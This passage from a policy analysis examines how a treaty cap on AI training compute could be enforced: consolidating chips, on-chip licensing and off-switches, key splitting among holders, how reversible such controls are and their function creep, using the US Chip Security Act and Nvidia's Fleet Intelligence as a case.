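Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centers that governments can track. This would make verification and later consolidation easier. But small users would lose their computing power if someone seized the site they rented from, whereas a university with its own 16 chips could keep working.

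Another safeguard is to make seized chips useless. Inspectors could carry a switch that disables the chips, but soldiers might stop them from using it. A safer design would have the chips stop working unless guards from several countries regularly confirmed that all was well. If the chips needed confirmation every 12 hours, captors could get at most 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from 100,000 H100s before the chips stopped. That is less than half a percent of the highest cap but four times MIRI's cap. Captors could also force the guards to confirm, so at least one person whose confirmation is required should be somewhere else.

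A temporary lock is better than destroying the chips at the first alarm. A false alarm that destroyed 100,000 H100s would waste about $3.1 billion, and anyone who learned to fake an alarm could destroy a rival's chips. If the army defeated a coup after two days, a lock would let the rightful owners restart their machines. The agreement could reserve destruction for chips whose captors seemed close to breaking the lock.

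Until chips can resist tampering by whoever seizes them, the only dependable way to disable a seized site from outside is to cut off or destroy something it needs, such as its power supply.

### Splitting the key among nine holders

A threshold signature scheme splits a signing key among several holders, so nobody has to hold the whole key. A license is valid only if enough of them take part in signing it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends this kind of arrangement to protect the key from theft.

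Suppose there are nine holders and any five can sign. Each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, or of losing their share to a thief, and these chances are independent. The chance that exactly five shares end up in the wrong hands is

126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.083 percent,

because there are 126 ways to choose five people from nine. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine shares gives a total of about 0.09 percent, or roughly one in 1,100. A single holder with the whole key would be more than a hundred times as risky. The result is very sensitive to the quality of the holders, though. If each had a 20 percent chance of being compromised, the total would rise to about 2 percent.

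The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. A government can order everyone on its territory to hand over their shares, and they may have no lawful way to refuse. The next table assumes that each government has a 10 percent chance of doing this and that nobody obtains shares in any other way.

| Where the nine shares are | Chance of misuse | Who can block all licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Nine different countries | 0.09 percent | Any five governments |
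| Three in each of three countries | 2.8 percent | Any two governments |
| Four in one country, five in different ones | 4.1 percent | The first government and any other, or the other five together |
| Five in one country, four elsewhere | 10 percent | The first government alone |

In the last case, splitting the key does nothing to protect it against the government that matters most. Even nine countries may not be independent if several are close allies, or if all the holders store their shares in the same type of device. A 1 percent chance that someone finds a flaw affecting every device would alone be more than ten times the probability of failure in the original calculation. AWS's zones in Bahrain were also supposed to fail separately, but the same attacks damaged several of them.

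Splitting the key also gives the holders a veto. If a license needs five of nine shares, any five holders can block it, because only four are left. The signers could guard better against misuse by requiring eight shares. With independent holders, the chance of misuse would then fall to about one in 12 million, but any two holders could stop every chip. If each holder were unavailable 10 percent of the time, because of illness, a failed network or a political quarrel, licensing would be halted 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.09 percent if only five shares were required.

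*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licenses that last for days, so that key holders have time to restore a broken connection, and emergency channels such as satellite links. The key holders could not stockpile licenses, because each would have to match a random number that the chip had just generated. Longer licenses give more protection against accidents and vetoes, but they give a government that leaves the agreement more time with working chips.

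The United States and China would each probably demand a veto, as they have in MIRI's draft. In that draft, a veto blocks an order to shut down a site, so the chips keep running, whereas in a license system, refusing to sign a license makes the chips stop. If every license needed both countries' approval, neither could secretly exempt its own chips from the limits, but either could halt the other's AI industry within days. The threat of retaliation might restrain them, though less so if one country depended much more heavily on its chips than the other did, or had already built some that needed no license.

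Slowing unlicensed chips instead of stopping them, as RAND suggests, would weaken the veto. At 1 percent of normal speed, two million chips would still have the computing power of 20,000 H100s at full speed. They would need at least a year and a half to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 14 hours to reach the cap in MIRI's draft.

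## How easily each system can be undone or extended to new purposes

A government may want to end an agreement because the danger has passed, or because others are using the system for purposes it never agreed to. How quickly it could do so depends on whether a guarded building, firmware or the chip's own circuits enforce the limit.

### Returning the chips and sending inspectors home

Ending consolidation would take only days for most chips, because the MIRI draft leaves the largest data centers where they are. Inspectors would remove their cameras, and the operators would keep running. Small holdings would take longer because they would have to be shipped back. If a tenth of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count had moved, and haulers could return 10,000 a day, the last would arrive after almost seven months. By then some owners would have put their old server rooms to other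 uses, and they might prefer to leave their chips in the secure building and keep using them over the network.

The chips might stay in the same building after inspections ended, and a later government could send guards back. The company running the building would earn fees from the remaining chip owners, and the inspectorate's staff would risk losing their jobs, so both would have reasons to argue against ending the system.

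Neither approach allows a state to take back what it has disclosed. A rival that has copied the register of chips will still have it after the agreement ends.

### Removing a control from a chip

An owner can delete location software that runs on the host computer, but not a license check in the firmware, because the chip accepts only firmware with a valid signature. To remove the check, whoever holds the signing key would have to release a version without it, and each owner would have to install that version. Nvidia ended its limit on cryptocurrency mining in much the same way in 2022, by releasing a driver that no longer applied it.

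The update could also make the chip reject older firmware, so that nobody could reload the version with the check. But the key's holder could still sign a newer version that restored it. Firmware controls are easy to remove and just as easy to restore, whereas consolidating the chips a second time would require moving the small holdings again.

| Control | How it ends | Who must act | What remains |
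|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of a large data center | Inspectors leave | The verifier or the host state | The building and the register |
| Small holdings in secure buildings | Owners take their chips back | Owners, haulers and building operators | The secure buildings |
| Location software on the host computer | The owner deletes it | The owner | Records already collected |
| License check in firmware | A signed update removes it | The key's holder, then every owner | The ability to restore it |
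| Off-switch in the chip's circuits | The authority keeps issuing licenses or publishes its key | The key's holders | The switch |
| Fuses already blown | It cannot end | Nobody | A dead chip |

An off-switch built into the circuits is the hardest to retire. No update can remove it, so someone would have to keep signing licenses for as long as the chips were in use. The key's holders could instead publish the private key, which would let owners sign their own licenses for every chip that accepts that key, but nobody could reverse this.

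If the inspectorate suddenly collapsed, chips in declared sites would keep running unchecked, whereas if the licensing authority collapsed, chips would stop when their licenses ran out. The sample license in Petrie's firmware design lasts just under six days. Even a final license covering five years of continuous work (about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles, or 315 sample licenses) would not reliably keep the chips running, because in Petrie's design a chip loses its unused allowance whenever its owner switches it off. The authority would have to release firmware without the license check before closing.

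### Adding a purpose nobody agreed to

Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. For example, states might set up a system to enforce a compute limit, and some of them might later want to use it to enforce trade sanctions.

At declared sites, inspectors would need the right to ask who was using the chips, and training to judge the answers. If the new check took a team two days at each of a thousand large sites, fifty teams would need forty days. During that time, any host government could notice the change and refuse entry.

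A licensing authority could make the same change without visiting anyone or altering any firmware, by refusing to renew the licenses of owners on a sanctions list. With six-day licenses, the new rule would apply to every running chip within a week. The authority could just as easily refuse licenses over unpaid taxes or political activity. Petrie and colleagues count the ease of changing rules as an advantage, and a treaty would need it to lower the cap as algorithms improve, but the chip cannot check whether the parties agreed to a change.

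A rule enforced by the chip alone can depend only on what the chip can measure, such as time, operations or connections. But inspectors inside a site can look into almost anything, including what a model is for.

Records kept at inspected sites can also be used for new purposes. Cankaya and colleagues designed a network recorder whose operator has to store copies of the traffic for later checks. The host country's police could demand those copies for an unrelated investigation without any foreign inspector's involvement.

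### The American record from December 2025

The United States has not adopted a compute limit, but its efforts to stop chip smuggling show how quickly rules for tracking chips can change. In December 2025, Nvidia announced the optional service later named Fleet Intelligence. The announcement covered energy use, overheating and faults, but not smuggling. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* noted at the time that the service's location feature could help enforce export restrictions.

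Congress had been considering compulsory checks since May 2025, when a bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), justified the checks partly on the grounds that, if they made smuggling easier to detect, the government could relax export controls and let more countries receive larger shipments.

The bill neither requires nor bans kill switches. It provides that nothing in it may be construed to "direct" the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chip owner could argue in court that Congress meant to rule out such mechanisms, and the government could answer that a law can permit something without directing it.

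On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June its lead sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a revised version to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment would give Commerce a year to require that exported AI chips have some means of showing whether anyone had diverted them. Commerce could accept location pings, site audits, or certificates from a reliable company. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

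Other parts of the June text would allow the system to expand. The Secretary could add any country to the list of forbidden destinations and set different requirements for different regions and companies. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, which is hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's assurance that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report.

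Commerce would also have to review possible "enhancements" within two years, then once a year for three more years, and it could require any it found appropriate. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, basic checks would be required by the end of 2027. Stronger checks from the first review could follow as late as the end of 2030, and those from the last review as late as 2033.

Nvidia moved faster than Congress, making Fleet Intelligence generally available at no charge in May 2026. On November 6, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join the service to become official Nvidia partners. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) adds that the service otherwise remained voluntary and that it was unclear whether existing partners would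 have to join.

On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. It gave no starting date (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026), and TechRadar found no published penalty for refusing.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the defense package. It also reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed and that the bill had changed little, but it cited unnamed sources, and nobody had yet published the final text. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

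Bill Foster, the Democratic co-sponsor, already wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. Infobae reports that next year he will propose requiring an operating license for every advanced processor, which the processor would have to verify before connecting. The Act would only help the government find a diverted chip, whereas Foster's plan could stop the chip from working. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That improves the plan's chances, though Foster has not yet introduced a bill.

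### Function creep or announced policy

Nvidia's maintenance tool can be read as a case of function creep. Nvidia offered it to customers and then, within a year, required some of them to use it for government audits. Nvidia did this by changing its own conditions, whereas the June text would make Commerce seek public comments before imposing a rule. Critics also expected the bill to lead to stronger controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that an earlier version would have the government study ways to check a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off. Foster's licenses would go a long way toward such controls.

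The same events also fit a lawful policy that its supporters announced in advance. The bill's text has been public since 2025, and lawmakers advertised the plan to study stronger controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, listed the study of enhancements in a summary published three weeks before the committee vote. Asianet Newsable reported after the vote that Commerce would study further safeguards against misuse and theft. Foster also had licenses in mind before tracking gained support. In May 2025, while still preparing his first proposal, he wanted to prevent chips from starting without the proper export license, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

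Congress has also weakened parts of the bill. The June text no longer names kill switches or workload checks as things to study and lists only a general category of methods to prevent unauthorized use. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March version as requiring checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text changed this to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also complains that the deadlines are longer than in the original bill.

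The bill fits the second reading better. Nvidia's software partly fits the first, because the company announced it for one purpose and then required it for another. But only its purpose and the number of people who had to use it changed. It still cannot disable a GPU, a limit TechSpot noted when Nvidia announced the software. This would only partly reassure a treaty partner, because foreign neoclouds had no vote on the requirement and Congress could pass Foster's licenses without asking any other country.

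Reuters reported in 2025 that American authorities had also hidden location trackers in selected chip shipments at high risk of diversion to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) argues that the government needs a warrant or the company's consent to do this. A published rule is more open than those secret trackers, but it covers every exporter, suspected of a crime or not, while the trackers covered only shipments under investigation.

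The largest extension of American control in late 2026 came through export licensing, not any function in the chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that in November the department began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, to keep Chinese companies from renting them remotely. Nvidia then told server makers to stop shipping to the four Southeast Asian countries. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies had 90 days to get a license by proving that they had no restricted firms as customers, and that one executive said nobody knew how to apply. A state that controls supply can therefore impose new conditions quickly without on-chip controls. Chips already delivered would keep running, though, and an operating license would let the state control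 those too.

### Sunset clauses

The June text has no sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a set date unless the parties renew it. Its compulsory reviews of enhancements would stop after about five years, but the requirement to track exported chips would continue. The Secretary could waive the requirement after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but only on grounds such as harm to American competitiveness. Misuse of the data is not one of the listed grounds.

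Sunset clauses suit inspections well. The INF Treaty limited inspections at missile factories to thirteen years, and inspectors can leave when their term ends. But if a chip's firmware checks for a license, the chip still won't run without one after the law expires. Designers could program the check to expire too, but the chip would need a reliable way to tell the date. An owner who controlled the chip's clock could set it forward to end the check early, and an authority that supplied signed dates could keep the check in force by withholding them.

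Counting clock cycles would avoid both problems, as long as the chip kept its count when it lost power. A check set to expire after five years of continuous work would last ten years on a chip that ran half the time.

An automatic end to the compute limit itself would be dangerous because governments would know the date and could prepare for it. Two million H100s could reach even the highest proposed cap six days after the limit ended. It would be safer to let any added purposes expire by default and keep the basic limit until the parties voted to end it.

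### Published code and shared consent

Publishing the firmware's source code before an update would give owners time to find and oppose a new function. They would also need to compile the code and check that the result matched the signed version, because a signature shows who approved the firmware, not what it does. A 90-day waiting period would allow a proper review but would delay urgent security fixes just as long.

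Published code does not limit what Nvidia does with the data from Fleet Intelligence, and it would not stop a licensing authority from refusing licenses for new reasons. The agreement would have to list the permitted reasons for refusal and give owners a way to appeal.

Requiring several parties to sign each update would keep one government from changing the rules alone. As with a split license key, if more signatures were required, it would take fewer states to block a useful change, but if fewer were required, some states could be bound by a rule they had rejected. States could require unanimity for new restrictions and only a majority for repairs, though they would have to inspect every repair for hidden restrictions.

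Existing chips accept firmware signed with the manufacturer's key. Nvidia could split its key among several states, but it could not prove that it had kept no copy. If it had kept one, the US government might be able to order it to sign an update that the other parties had refused. Only new chips, built to accept a key that no company had ever held whole, would fully remove this risk.

### Fixed circuits and the replacement of chips

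Designers could prevent anyone from adding new rules to a chip by building the control as a fixed circuit that does one job. A circuit that only counts operations can never read a user's data or switch the chip off. But nobody can repair a fault in it, and a limit built into the circuit soon becomes outdated. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a limit that was right when the chip was made would be 27 times too high after three years.

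Fixed circuits are therefore better for measuring computation than for enforcing a cap on it. The verifier could compare the measured amount with a limit in the treaty, and the parties could change that limit. A government could still use the measurements for another purpose, such as taxing computation.

Chips also wear out, so an on-chip control could end without anyone removing it, though slowly. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, about a tenth would still be working after ten years. The control would disappear only if manufacturers left it out of later chips, and so far each generation has tended to gain functions. For instance, customers who replace their H100s with chips that Fleet Intelligence can attest will have hardware that is easier to monitor.

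Declared sites have no natural end date of this kind, because operators install new chips in the same racks. Inspections would continue until the parties agreed to stop them or the host state sent the inspectors away.
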